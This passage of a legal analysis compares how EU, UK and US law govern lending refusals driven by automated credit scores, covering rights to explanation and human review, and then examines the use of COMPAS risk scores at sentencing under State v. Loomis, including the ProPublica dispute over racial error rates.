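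A reviewer's record of always agreeing with the score doesn't by itself show whether she is really reviewing the files. Suppose she handles 200 poor scores a year, and one such applicant in 100 deserves a loan because of facts she can see. Even if she catches every one, there is about a 13 percent chance that she will go a year without an override because no deserving applicant appears. If one in 20 deserved a loan, that chance would be only about 1 in 28,000, and a year without an override would be strong evidence that she wasn't really reviewing the files. A regulator would have to examine a sample of the refused applications to know which rate was closer to the truth.

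Many banks use a bureau's score alongside other information. The German bank in HIIG's case study feeds the score into its own model, which makes it harder to tell how strongly the bank relies on the score. The bank might refuse 95 of every 100 applicants with poor bureau scores, but if most of them also had low incomes and large debts, it might have refused them anyway. It would be better to compare applicants with similar incomes and debts but different bureau scores. If the bank nearly always made the same decision about them, the score would matter little.

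It is less clear whether the reasoning in *SCHUFA* extends to a score that the bank calculates itself. An analyst may follow her own bank's model as closely as a credit bureau's. But the bank knows how its own model works, so the information gap that troubled the CJEU doesn't arise. A court could treat such a score as only one step in the bank's decision and ask whether the analyst's involvement was real.

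Article 22 therefore lets an applicant demand a human reviewer if the model refuses them outright. Oddly, it gives no such right to an applicant refused after an analyst's five minutes of genuine but careless review, because that refusal wasn't solely automated.

### What an explanation must contain

A borrower can contest a decision effectively only if she knows what produced it. In the CJEU case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had assessed her automatically and concluded that she could not be relied on to pay.

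The agency told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that this explanation was not enough, but the authority responsible for enforcing the ruling decided that the agency had already complied. CK then went to the administrative court in Vienna. There were strong signs that the information she had received was false, because it described her credit as very good.

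An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the agency to disclose CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value it gave her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after CK's, calculated by the same rule, so that CK could check whether the agency was telling the truth.

The CJEU held that the GDPR gives people in CK's position a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company applied to their data. A company cannot satisfy this right by handing over a complex formula or describing every step of the calculation, because neither is concise and intelligible. It also cannot refuse to explain a system because the system is complicated. The explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the company used.

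For a credit profile, the CJEU suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how much different data would have changed the result. Suppose an applicant scores 480 and needs 500. Each extra €100 of monthly income adds 8 points, and an unpaid phone bill subtracts 30. The lender could tell her that she would have passed with €250 more income or without the bill. If the bill belongs to a former tenant at her address, she would then know to contest it, which she could not have learned from a description such as "equal weighting".

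But an explanation of this kind could cover the applicant's income and phone bill and leave out that her neighborhood lowered her score by 40 points. She should at least be told that the system used her address, but she would need to know its effect to judge whether the score disadvantaged people from her neighborhood.

Companies often resist disclosure by claiming trade secrecy. The CJEU held that a company making this claim must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the competing interests and decides how much the person may see. An Austrian rule generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The CJEU ruled that the GDPR doesn't allow a state to decide the outcome in advance.

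### Review under the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. The Consumer Credit Directive covers many of the lending decisions that this excludes. Its Article 18, *Obligation to assess the creditworthiness of the consumer* (2023), lets applicants request human review when an assessment "involves the use of automated processing of personal data". An applicant can therefore request a review even if an analyst made the refusal after seeing a yellow light from the model.

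The consumer can obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision. She can give her view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. A lender that rejects her application must say so without delay, and must tell her that it used automated processing, that she has a right to a human assessment, and how to contest the result.

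The borrower holds these rights against the lender, so a bank that buys scores from a bureau will need to know enough about them to explain their role. The borrower can ask the bank how the score affected her application, and under *SCHUFA* she may also be able to ask the bureau how it produced the score.

Under Article 18 of the directive, a lender may give credit only if the assessment indicates that the consumer is likely to meet her obligations, so a reviewer can't approve a loan out of sympathy. According to the preamble, a review need not lead to a loan, and a lender may still refuse someone who passes the assessment.

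A lender that assessed a borrower's creditworthiness badly cannot later cancel the loan or worsen its terms for that reason, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. The lender therefore bears the cost of a careless approval, which gives its reviewers a reason to be cautious about overriding a refusal.

Article 18 contains few rules about the quality of the review. It sets no deadline or minimum time, and it doesn't require the reviewer to be someone other than the employee who made the original decision. The directive requires lenders to ensure that their staff have adequate knowledge, but a bank could satisfy a consumer's request for an explanation without finding out whether its reviewers correct errors.

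Whether consumers can use these rights depends on national law. Member states had to adopt the necessary rules by 20 November 2025 and apply them from 20 November 2026. Existing contracts generally stay under the old rules, according to Calea Europeană's *Noi norme europene pentru creditele de consum se aplică din 20 noiembrie* (2026).

Many states missed the first deadline. In January 2026 the European Commission opened proceedings against 23 of the 27 member states for failing to notify it that they had fully transposed the directive into national law. CNA's *EU infringements against Cyprus on tax and consumer credit agreements* lists the 23. Politis' *Προειδοποίηση ΕΕ στην Κύπρο για κενό στη νομοθεσία των καταναλωτικών δανείων* reports that by 1 October the number had fallen to 16, including France, Spain, Poland and the Netherlands. The Commission gave those states two months to respond,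 after which it could take them to the CJEU and ask for fines.

Germany and Austria were on the January list but not the October one. Fellner Wratzfeld & Partners' *The New Consumer Credit Law Amendment Act 2026 (VerKRÄG 2026)* (2026) dates Austria's new law to May. Ireland was still on the October list but has since adopted regulations that apply from 20 November, according to Legal 500's *Consumer Credit Directive II (CCD2)* (2026).

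The Commission's count doesn't show how many states have no new rules. Vixio's *Mapping EU Legislation* lists France as having fully transposed the directive in September 2025, but France was on the Commission's list more than a year later. A state can pass most of the necessary law and still fail to notify the Commission that it has finished.

The delay matters to borrowers because a directive, unlike the GDPR, generally cannot impose duties on a private company by itself. If a state hasn't transposed Article 18, a consumer there cannot simply demand the review from her bank. A national court must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as it can, and the consumer may be able to claim compensation from the state, but both options are slow for someone who wants a loan now.

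### Oversight under the AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classes AI systems as high-risk if they evaluate people's creditworthiness or set their credit scores, except when they are used to detect financial fraud. The reason given in its preamble is that these systems determine access to money and to essential services such as housing and electricity. Some AI systems for courts are also high-risk.

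Under Article 14 of the Act, the company that builds a high-risk system must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stay aware of automation bias. Under Article 26, a lender using the system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

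A warning on an analyst's screen might help her remain aware of automation bias, but she could still fail to resist it. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre has run an experiment on whether overseers improve lending decisions. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that an overseer must catch.

A borrower who wants a person to reconsider her application must rely on the GDPR or the Consumer Credit Directive, because the AI Act's oversight duty doesn't give her a right to a fresh human decision. A bank could train its staff well, monitor its model closely and still refuse her automatically if Article 22 of the GDPR allowed it. The Act does give people a right to an explanation of the AI system's role in certain harmful decisions, where other EU law doesn't already provide one.

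Some credit systems may not count as AI under the Act, which covers systems that infer from their inputs how to produce an output. Its preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written by people, so many of the fixed if-then rules that HIIG found in banks could fall outside the Act. The status of simple statistical scorecards is less certain. Article 22 and the directive apply whether or not a system counts as AI, because both refer to automated processing.

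The EU has postponed the AI Act's high-risk rules for lenders from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Consumer Credit Directive's rights to human review therefore apply more than a year before the AI Act's duty to make oversight effective.

### The United Kingdom's test

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU but has since changed the rules on automated decisions. According to EdLaw, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached through profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics.

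An employee who signs every refusal without looking at the file would not be meaningfully involved in the decision. British legislation now states that human involvement must be meaningful, while in the EU this principle comes mainly from the 2018 guidelines. But "meaningful" leaves many cases open, such as that of an analyst who spends three minutes on a file and has the power to approve the loan. A British minister can make regulations that settle the question for particular kinds of case.

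EU law prohibits significant decisions that are solely automated unless an exception applies. British law now generally allows them if the company has a lawful reason to process the data and offers safeguards. Tighter restrictions apply to sensitive data. A British lender that uses only ordinary financial data no longer has to show that automation is necessary for the contract.

A British applicant refused by an automated system has much the same protection as an EU applicant has under Article 22. The lender must provide information about the decision and let her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards don't apply if an analyst was meaningfully involved in refusing her, but an EU consumer in that position could still request a review under the Consumer Credit Directive.

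British courts may consider *SCHUFA* but don't have to follow it, because the CJEU decided it after the UK left the EU's legal system. A British credit bureau could argue that it only supplies a score and that the lender makes the decision. The instruction to consider profiling would help an applicant show that her lender's employee had no meaningful role, but it doesn't by itself make the bureau responsible for the refusal.

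## What does United States law require when a model refuses a loan?

US federal law gives borrowers the right to know why a lender refused them, but no general right to have a person reconsider the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), which prohibits discrimination in lending, requires lenders to give reasons for a refusal, whether an employee or a model made the decision. A Colorado law due to take effect on 1 January 2027 will let some refused borrowers ask for human review, although a lawsuit may delay its enforcement.

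### The notice of reasons

Regulation B, which implements ECOA, sets out the lender's duties in section 1002.9. A lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses, it must send an adverse action notice that either gives specific reasons or tells the applicant she has 60 days to ask for them. The reasons it gives must be the principal ones for the refusal. The lender cannot simply say that she fell short of its internal standards or failed to reach a qualifying score.

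Under the official commentary on Regulation B, lenders may choose how to identify the main reasons for refusing a loan. Suppose a lender's model adds up points for four factors and refuses a car loan to anyone who scores below 600. If an applicant scores 490, one accepted method is to find the factors on which she fell furthest below the average for applicants who only just passed.

| Factor | Her points | Average for those who just passed | Shortfall |
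|---|---|---|---|
| Repayment record | 120 | 190 | 70 |
| Debt relative to income | 130 | 170 | 40 |
| Time in current job | 90 | 105 | 15 |
| Length of credit history | 150 | 140 | none |

A lender would break the rule if its notice gave only the reason "you did not reach our minimum score". It could instead write "collection action or judgment", "excessive obligations in relation to income" and "length of employment", which are all close to reasons on the regulation's sample form. The lender cannot pick the nearest reason on the form if the model used something else. If the model had lowered the applicant's score for shopping at discount stores, and this was a principal reason for the refusal, the lender would have to say so in the notice, even if the connection with repaying a loan seemed strange to her.

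The lender still doesn't have to explain in the notice how or why a factor counted against her, so she might not learn that the model used last year's income. It also doesn't have to say what would have changed the result, which is the kind of explanation the CJEU suggested for credit profiles in Europe.

When a model adds up points, a lender can find the main reasons for a refusal by subtraction, but some models combine factors in more complicated ways. A model might approve an applicant with a large debt and a long-standing job, or one with little debt and a new job, but refuse one with a large debt and a new job. Changing either fact would reverse the refusal, so neither is obviously the main reason. Regulation B has no exception for complicated models, so the lender must still give the actual reasons.

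An employee's judgment can also be one of the reasons for a refusal. Some lenders have a "gray band" of scores that lead to neither approval nor refusal, much like the German bank's yellow light. If an analyst assesses the file and refuses the loan, the commentary requires reasons from both the score and her assessment. If she refused mainly because she doubted that the applicant's new employer would stay in business, she could not attribute the whole decision to the model.

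If the lender used a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to name the credit bureau and disclose any credit score it relied on. The applicant can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it, and the bureau generally has 30 days to investigate. If the woman in Denver finds an unpaid debt that belongs to a stranger with a similar name, she can have it removed. But neither federal law requires the lender to reopen her application, so she would have to apply again or persuade the lender to reconsider.

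### Patterns across many loans

An applicant cannot learn from an adverse action notice whether the model refuses one racial group more often than another. Suppose a model penalizes people who moved recently, and therefore refuses 30 percent of Black applicants and 15 percent of white applicants who are equally likely to repay. This can happen without anyone at the lender intending it. Until July 2026, Regulation B dealt with such cases through the "effects test", also called disparate impact. A lender had to show that a neutral-looking practice with unequal effects met a legitimate business need, and it could still lose if a less discriminatory practice would have met that need.

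The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency that writes Regulation B, removed the test in a rule that took effect on 21 July 2026. According to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the other two main changes are a narrower ban on discouraging people from applying and new limits on credit programs for disadvantaged groups. None of the three changes concerns the notice of reasons.

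According to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026), the CFPB had already stopped using disparate impact in its supervision and enforcement and was looking instead for direct evidence of intentional discrimination. Such evidence will often be hard to find in a model, because a model that never receives an applicant's race can still produce the disparity in the example, and its weights would not show that anyone intended it.

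The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections* that the new rule contradicts 50 years of consistent authority from Congress, the courts and regulators. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026), considers it unclear whether courts will accept the CFPB's interpretation. Courts have not had to defer to an agency's reading of a statute since 2024. Mortgage applicants can also rely on the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015.

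Human review of individual refusals is a poor substitute for the effects test. A loan officer might excuse one applicant's recent move after hearing that she moved to care for her mother, but the officer could not tell from her file that the penalty for recent moves falls twice as heavily on one group.

Bank supervisors have considered human decisions across many loans, mainly to protect banks from losses. The Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on models, SR 11-7, which preceded SR 26-2 (2026), told banks to evaluate why employees overrode a model and to track the outcomes. It treated frequent overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, as a sign that the model might need revision. Suppose a model estimates a 12 percent risk of default for each of 100 applicants, analysts approve them all, and only four default. The analysts may know something the model lacks, or the model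 may overestimate risk for everyone in that range. Either finding could help the bank improve the model. But the 2011 guidance did not give other applicants a right to an analyst's review.

### When a score "materially influences" a decision

On 14 May 2026, Colorado's governor signed the state's new law, which replaced a 2024 act that never took effect. Holland & Knight (2026) call the 2024 act the first American law to impose broad obligations on developers and users of high-risk AI systems. It would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' impact every year. Jones Walker's *The Colorado AI Law You Prepared For Is Gone* (2026) notes that the new law drops both duties. Colorado and the CFPB have thus both moved away from checking a model's effects on whole groups. However, Colorado's new law confirms that lenders and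 developers can still be liable under the state's existing discrimination laws.

The Colorado General Assembly's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and produces an output, such as a score or recommendation, that "materially influences" an important decision about someone in lending or certain other areas. An output has material influence if it is more than a trivial factor in the decision and also affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring applicants or by otherwise meaningfully altering how the decision is made.

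A lender cannot avoid the Act by having an employee make the final decision. Under the rules that Colorado's Department of Law adopted in November 2026, an output may have material influence if the person responsible for the decision reviews it, if the company uses it to filter or narrow the information considered, or if it decides the matter without meaningful human involvement. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) summarizes these rules and discusses a manager who mostly interviews the candidates an AI tool has ranked highest. The same would probably apply to a loan analyst who reads the model's score before opening the file.

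The Act therefore covers many refusals that an analyst's genuine involvement would take outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) stresses that Colorado has no general exception for decisions that a person reviews.

The Act excludes clerical uses and tools that only organize or summarize information. It would probably not cover an AI system that lists an applicant's monthly income and spending for an analyst. If the system added that the applicant was "likely to miss payments", it would be making a prediction, and the Act could apply. The Act also excludes technology for preventing fraud, so an applicant whom a fraud check wrongly blocks may have no right to review under it.

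Colorado's adopted AI rules extend to loan servicing and debt collection, according to PYMNTS's *Colorado’s AI Rules Reach Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A lender may therefore have to comply when it uses a model to decide how to treat a borrower who has fallen behind, as well as whether to make a new loan.

California's rules on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC*, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) calls the two states' thresholds vastly different. California's rules cover technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, so a decision can fall outside them if an analyst is genuinely involved. They also exempt much of the personal data that lenders hold, because a federal financial privacy law already covers it.

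### Notice, correction and review

A lender must notify applicants before it uses a covered system, which it can do with a prominent notice or link near the application form. If the lender decides against an applicant, it has 30 days from the decision to describe it in plain language and explain the system's role. The lender must also tell the applicant how to find out the system's name, its developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used, and explain the applicant's rights to correct their data and ask for human review.

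A lender can use its federal adverse action notice to meet Colorado's disclosure requirements, but only if the notice includes everything Colorado requires. A list of reasons that didn't mention the model would not be enough. The lender could add a few sentences saying that an automated score influenced the refusal and explaining how to learn more. It can withhold trade secrets but must tell the applicant that it has done so.

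The right to correction covers false or materially inaccurate personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores. An applicant can use it to challenge a debt that isn't hers, but not to demand that the lender change a predicted 12 percent risk of default because she thinks it is too high.

The applicant can challenge the refusal itself by requesting meaningful human review, which Colorado's law defines more fully than the GDPR does. The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to approve, change or override the decision. The reviewer must also consider the relevant "primary evidence" available, which in lending would presumably include pay slips and bank statements, and have enough information to understand the score's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data used and the principal factors behind it.

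The definition also requires that the reviewer "does not default to the system output". She may agree with the model, but she has to base her decision on the evidence, and her agreement alone doesn't show whether she did. The lender must keep, for at least three years, records that show it complied, but the Act does not specify how much detail they must include about the reviewer's reasoning.

The lender has to offer this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". According to PYMNTS, the adopted rules specify when a company can decline a request. If cost alone decided what was reasonable, the right would be weakest for people borrowing very small sums, who may have the fewest alternatives. Suppose a review takes half an hour and costs the lender $30. That is little compared with the $1,500 the lender would earn on a car loan, but more than the $25 it would earn on a $200 loan.

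### One refusal under both laws

Suppose the woman in Denver completes her application on 4 January 2027 and the model refuses it on 11 January. The federal deadline for telling her is 3 February, 30 days after the application, and Colorado's deadline is 10 February, 30 days after the decision. The lender sends one letter on 20 January that satisfies both laws. The letter gives the three reasons, names the credit bureau and explains that an automated score influenced the refusal.

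The first reason, a debt in collection, leads her to the stranger's unpaid bill. She disputes it with the bureau, which removes it. Her repayment record is now worth 190 points instead of 120, which raises her total to 560, still 40 points short. If she had only her federal rights, she could reapply, but the same model would refuse her again.

The second reason is her debt relative to her income. She started a better-paid job in November, but the model used her income for the previous year. Although that figure is a poor guide to what she earns now, it is accurate, so the right to correct false data doesn't help her.

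Under Colorado's Act she can ask for a human review and send the lender her employment contract and two pay slips. The reviewer must consider the pay slips and cannot just run the model again and report that she still fails. If the reviewer uses the new salary, her points for debt relative to income rise from 130 to 175 and her total reaches 605, which is enough to pass. The Act still allows the reviewer to refuse the loan because two months in a job is too short to rely on.

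If reviewers kept finding the same problem, the lender could ask every applicant for a recent pay slip, which would also help those who never request a review.

### Enforcement and the xAI lawsuit

If the lender ignored her request, she could not sue it under the Act, because only Colorado's attorney general can enforce these rights. ECOA, by contrast, lets an applicant sue a lender that fails to give her a proper notice of reasons. Until 2030, the attorney general must usually give a company 60 days to fix a correctable violation before taking action, unless the violation is knowing or repeated. A lender that wrongly declined one review could therefore often avoid a penalty by carrying it out late.

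Enforcement will also depend on staff. For the 2026–27 fiscal year, the legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 to implement the Act, assuming it would need 0.4 of a full-time employee. In October the department said the attorney general would focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapted. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that this statement doesn't bind the attorney general and gives businesses nothing definite to plan around. The statement also gives borrowers little assurance, since a careless review is unlikely to be an egregious violation.

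The AI company xAI has challenged the Act in the federal court in Colorado. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, explains that xAI has 28 days after the final rules are adopted to ask the court to block the Act. The department adopted the rules around 20 November, so the deadline should fall around 18 December, though xAI may decide not to file. Under a court order that both sides requested, the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's motion. The order doesn't change when companies must start complying, which is still 1 January 2027.

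Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026) describes a letter in which the Department of Law states that the Act does not bind state and local governments. The department encourages them to comply voluntarily when they provide essential services. A Colorado lender may therefore have to let an applicant challenge a score that led it to refuse her a car loan, but the Act gives a defendant no similar right when a Colorado judge uses a risk score at sentencing.

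## What may a court do with a risk score or an AI system at sentencing?

A Wisconsin judge may consider a risk score at sentencing but may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or for how long. The state's supreme court set this rule in *State v. Loomis* in 2016, and it binds only Wisconsin courts. In the European Union, the AI Act regulates how risk-scoring systems are designed and supervised but leaves the use of a score in setting a sentence mostly to national criminal law. Draft rules for Indian courts would ban risk scoring by AI. Courts have also begun to write rules for generative AI, which drafts text instead of giving a score.

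### How the score reached the judge

In early 2013, Wisconsin prosecutors charged Eric Loomis with five offenses connected with a drive-by shooting in La Crosse. They believed he had driven the car during the shooting, but Loomis said he had driven it only afterward. He pleaded guilty to two of the less serious charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent, according to the court's opinion (*State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, reproduced on FindLaw). The other three charges were dismissed under the plea agreement, but the judge could still consider them at sentencing.

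The pre-sentence report included a COMPAS assessment based on Loomis's criminal file and an interview with him. He scored high, on scales of one to ten, for risk of pretrial misconduct, reoffending and violent reoffending. The report also contained a warning that the scores were not meant to determine how severe a sentence should be or whether an offender should go to prison.

The prosecutor nevertheless told the judge that the scores were factors in choosing the sentence. The judge ruled out probation, citing the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record under supervision and "the risk assessment tools that have been utilized". He sentenced Loomis to six years in prison and five years of supervision after release. The maximum for the two offenses was 17 and a half years in prison.

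Plenty of other evidence weighed against leniency. The Wisconsin Department of Justice's *Brief in Opposition* (2017) points out that Loomis had left prison only two months before his arrest and that police had arrested or charged him four times while he was on probation. When Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, the judge said COMPAS had only corroborated his own view and that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without it.

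### Loomis's three objections

Loomis argued that the use of COMPAS violated his right to due process. Justice Ann Walsh Bradley (2016), writing for the court in *State v. Loomis*, rejected his arguments.

Loomis claimed that he had a right to a sentence based on accurate information but could not check the score, because Northpointe, the company that developed COMPAS, treated its method as a trade secret. He compared his case to *Gardner v. Florida* (1977), in which a judge had imposed a death sentence after reading a confidential part of a report that the defense never saw. The Wisconsin court replied that Loomis and his judge had read the same assessment, which listed 21 questions and answers, including that he had 12 earlier arrests. The court said he could correct any wrong answer and argue that other facts showed the score was too high. It acknowledged that he could not examine how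 COMPAS turned the answers into a score.

Loomis also claimed a right to an individualized sentence. His expert witness compared COMPAS to how insurers assess groups of drivers. The state's corrections department acknowledged that a young, unemployed offender who was first arrested at an early age and has failed under supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even if he has never committed a violent offense. The department expected its staff to disagree with the computed risk in about 10 percent of cases. The court held that a sentence remains individualized if the judge weighs the score with other information and is free to reject it.

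Loomis's last objection was that COMPAS took gender into account. The court answered that this made the scores more accurate. Suppose 40 percent of men and 20 percent of women with otherwise identical records reoffend. If the two groups are the same size, an instrument that ignores gender will give everyone a risk of 30 percent, which is too low for the men and too high for the women. Loomis replied that an accurate generalization about men can still be an unconstitutional reason to punish one of them. The court didn't have to decide whether using gender violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, because he had not relied on that guarantee. It also found no proof that the judge had based the sentence on gender.

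Loomis and the state could not agree on how COMPAS used gender because the formula was secret. Loomis thought it counted being male as a risk factor. The state said COMPAS scored men and women the same way and then compared each offender with others of the same gender.

All seven justices agreed that Loomis's sentence should stand. In 2017 the US Supreme Court declined to hear his appeal, which left the Wisconsin ruling in place without endorsing it. The Wisconsin Department of Justice had urged the Court to wait, noting that only one other state supreme court, Indiana's, had considered risk assessment tools in detail. The Indiana court had also allowed them.

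### What Wisconsin judges may and may not do

A Wisconsin judge may use a COMPAS risk score to help identify low-risk offenders who could be spared prison, to assess whether an offender can be supervised safely in the community, and to set the conditions of that supervision, such as drug tests or electronic monitoring. The judge may not use it to determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. Even in assessing whether supervision would be safe, the judge may not treat the score as the deciding factor. The judge must also explain which other factors independently support the sentence.

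These rules are hard to apply together. A judge who decides that an offender is too dangerous for supervision in the community will usually send him to prison, so a score the judge may use for the first decision will also affect the second. Using scores to keep low-risk offenders out of prison has a similar effect on the others. If two thieves both face prison and a low score helps one get probation, the other is in prison partly because his score was higher.

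Chief Justice Patience Roggensack tried to clarify the rule in a separate opinion, writing that a judge may "consider" COMPAS, meaning weigh it along with other evidence, but may not "rely" on it, meaning depend on it for the sentence. The distinction is clear enough when the other evidence plainly justifies prison, as the court believed it did for Loomis, but less clear when a judge who is undecided between prison and probation chooses prison after seeing a high score. The score has then determined the sentence, which seems to be what the court prohibited. Applied strictly, the ruling lets a high score support a prison sentence only when the judge would have imposed it anyway. The score can have more influence on the terms of supervision, for instance by helping a judge choose between weekly and monthly drug tests.

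The court also required every pre-sentence report with a COMPAS score to contain a written warning. The warning must tell the judge that:

- Northpointe has refused to disclose how it weighs the factors or calculates the scores.
- The scores identify groups of high-risk offenders and cannot single out a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have raised questions about whether COMPAS disproportionately rates minority offenders as high-risk.
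- COMPAS compares offenders with a national sample, and nobody has yet completed a study checking it on Wisconsin's population. Such instruments need constant monitoring as populations change.
- Northpointe developed COMPAS for decisions about treatment, supervision and parole, and not for sentencing.

The court expected officials to update the warning as research progressed. A Wisconsin validation study, for example, could replace the statement that none existed.

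### Whether a warning makes up for secrecy

An unsigned comment on the case in the *Harvard Law Review* (2017) argues that the warning is unlikely to work because it tells judges to be skeptical but not how skeptical to be. A judge who reads that studies "have raised questions" about minority offenders doesn't learn which studies, how large the differences were or whether other researchers disagreed. She might ignore a useful score or make only a token adjustment to a bad one.

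The justices' own difficulties support this criticism. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides' lawyers how COMPAS worked and had received few answers. The court refused Northpointe's offer to submit a brief, although it "needed all the help it could get," she wrote. A trial judge with a busy calendar and a one-page warning is in a worse position than seven justices who had read briefs and heard argument. Abrahamson wanted sentencing judges to explain an instrument's strengths, weaknesses and relevance on the record, which would at least give an appeal court an explanation to review.

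Loomis's opportunity to check his answers had some value. If the assessment listed 12 arrests and he had only 10, he could have asked for a correction and a new score. But a score can be misleading even when the answers are correct. Suppose an offender lost his job because a factory closed, and unemployment raised his score from 6 to 8. His lawyer could argue that the two extra points are poor evidence about him, but would need to see the weights to know whether unemployment added two points or none.

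Secrecy also makes it hard to know whether a score adds any evidence. According to Northpointe's guide for practitioners, the risk scores depend largely on criminal history. Loomis's judge had already considered his criminal history when he treated the high scores as corroboration, so the scores may have largely repeated evidence the judge already had. COMPAS may also have used information that the judge had not considered, but neither he nor Loomis could tell how much it mattered.

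No one can verify a judge's later statement that the score made no difference. The *Harvard Law Review* comment cites research on anchoring, people's tendency to shift an estimate toward a number they have just seen, even when that number is weak evidence. A judge inclined toward four years might see a high score, settle on five and sincerely believe that she chose five because of the offender's record alone.

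The court's position has a reasonable defense. Judges have long listened to probation officers and psychiatrists who cannot say exactly how they weigh each fact, and before risk instruments many judges predicted reoffending by intuition. Researchers can also test an instrument without knowing its weights, by comparing its scores with what offenders later do, and Wisconsin could have done this. A New York study found that COMPAS predicted reoffending satisfactorily. A 2007 review for California's prison system found no sound evidence that it did. A 2010 study there found it reliable, but its scale for violence fell short of the usual standard.

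This defense shows that validation can answer some of the worries about secrecy, but not that a warning can. A judge told that 55 percent of Wisconsin offenders with a score of 8 reoffended within three years would know roughly what an 8 meant, but a judge told that nobody had checked would not. Even good validation would not help an offender find out why his own score was high. The *Harvard Law Review* comment suggests excluding instruments with secret methods, or limiting their use until more studies exist. Courts could exclude these instruments and still use risk scores, since Virginia and the designers of the PSA publish their methods.

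### The dispute over racial error rates

Two months before the *Loomis* decision, the news organization ProPublica published an analysis of COMPAS scores for about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labeled Black defendants as higher-risk at nearly twice the rate of white defendants. Among those who did reoffend, it had labeled white defendants as low-risk more often than Black defendants. ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black people.

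Northpointe replied that ProPublica had used the wrong test. It argued that a score should mean the same thing whoever receives it, and that Black and white defendants labeled high-risk had reoffended at similar rates. Both sides could be right about the numbers because they counted the same mistakes, people labeled high-risk who did not reoffend, but divided them by different totals. ProPublica divided by everyone who did not reoffend, while Northpointe divided by everyone labeled high-risk.

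Huq noted that an imperfect instrument cannot satisfy both standards when two groups reoffend at different rates. The table shows three ways of designing a score for two hypothetical groups of 100 defendants each. In group A, 60 will reoffend and 40 will not. In group B, 30 will reoffend and 70 will not.

| What the score equalizes | Group | Labeled high-risk | Share of these who reoffend | Non-reoffenders wrongly labeled | Reoffenders missed |
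|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the label | A | 50 | 40 of 50 (80%) | 10 of 40 (25%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| | B | 25 | 20 of 25 (80%) | 5 of 70 (7%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Both error rates | A | 44 | 40 of 44 (91%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 20 of 60 (33%) |
| | B | 27 | 20 of 27 (74%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 10 of 30 (33%) |
| Meaning and wrong labels | A | 20 | 16 of 20 (80%) | 4 of 40 (10%) | 44 of 60 (73%) |
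| | B | 35 | 28 of 35 (80%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 2 of 30 (7%) |

Northpointe's standard produces a gap between the groups' rates of wrong labels, like the one ProPublica found. If those rates are equal, as ProPublica wanted, a judge who treats the label as equally strong evidence for everyone will overestimate the danger from group B. The label can be equally strong evidence for both groups and have equal rates of wrong labels, but only if it identifies 28 of the 30 reoffenders in group B and misses 44 of the 60 in group A.

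The reason is simple arithmetic. Let b be the share of a group who reoffend, s the share of reoffenders the instrument labels high-risk, and v the share of labeled people who reoffend. The share of non-reoffenders who wrongly receive the label is then

s × b / (1 − b) × (1 − v) / v

If s and v are the same for both groups, the rate of wrong labels can differ only because of b / (1 − b). That fraction is 60/40, or 1.5, in group A and 30/70, or about 0.43, in group B, so the rate is 3.5 times as high in A. The gap disappears if the groups reoffend at the same rate or if everyone who receives the label reoffends, but no existing instrument comes close to meeting the second condition.

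The arithmetic doesn't show that COMPAS was fair. Researchers usually measure reoffending by new arrests or convictions, which depend partly on where police patrol and whom they stop. If ten of the 60 reoffenders in group A had committed minor offenses for which police would not have arrested anyone in group B, the true difference between the groups would be smaller than the recorded one. An instrument trained on those records could predict arrest equally reliably for both groups and still overestimate how often people in group A commit crimes.

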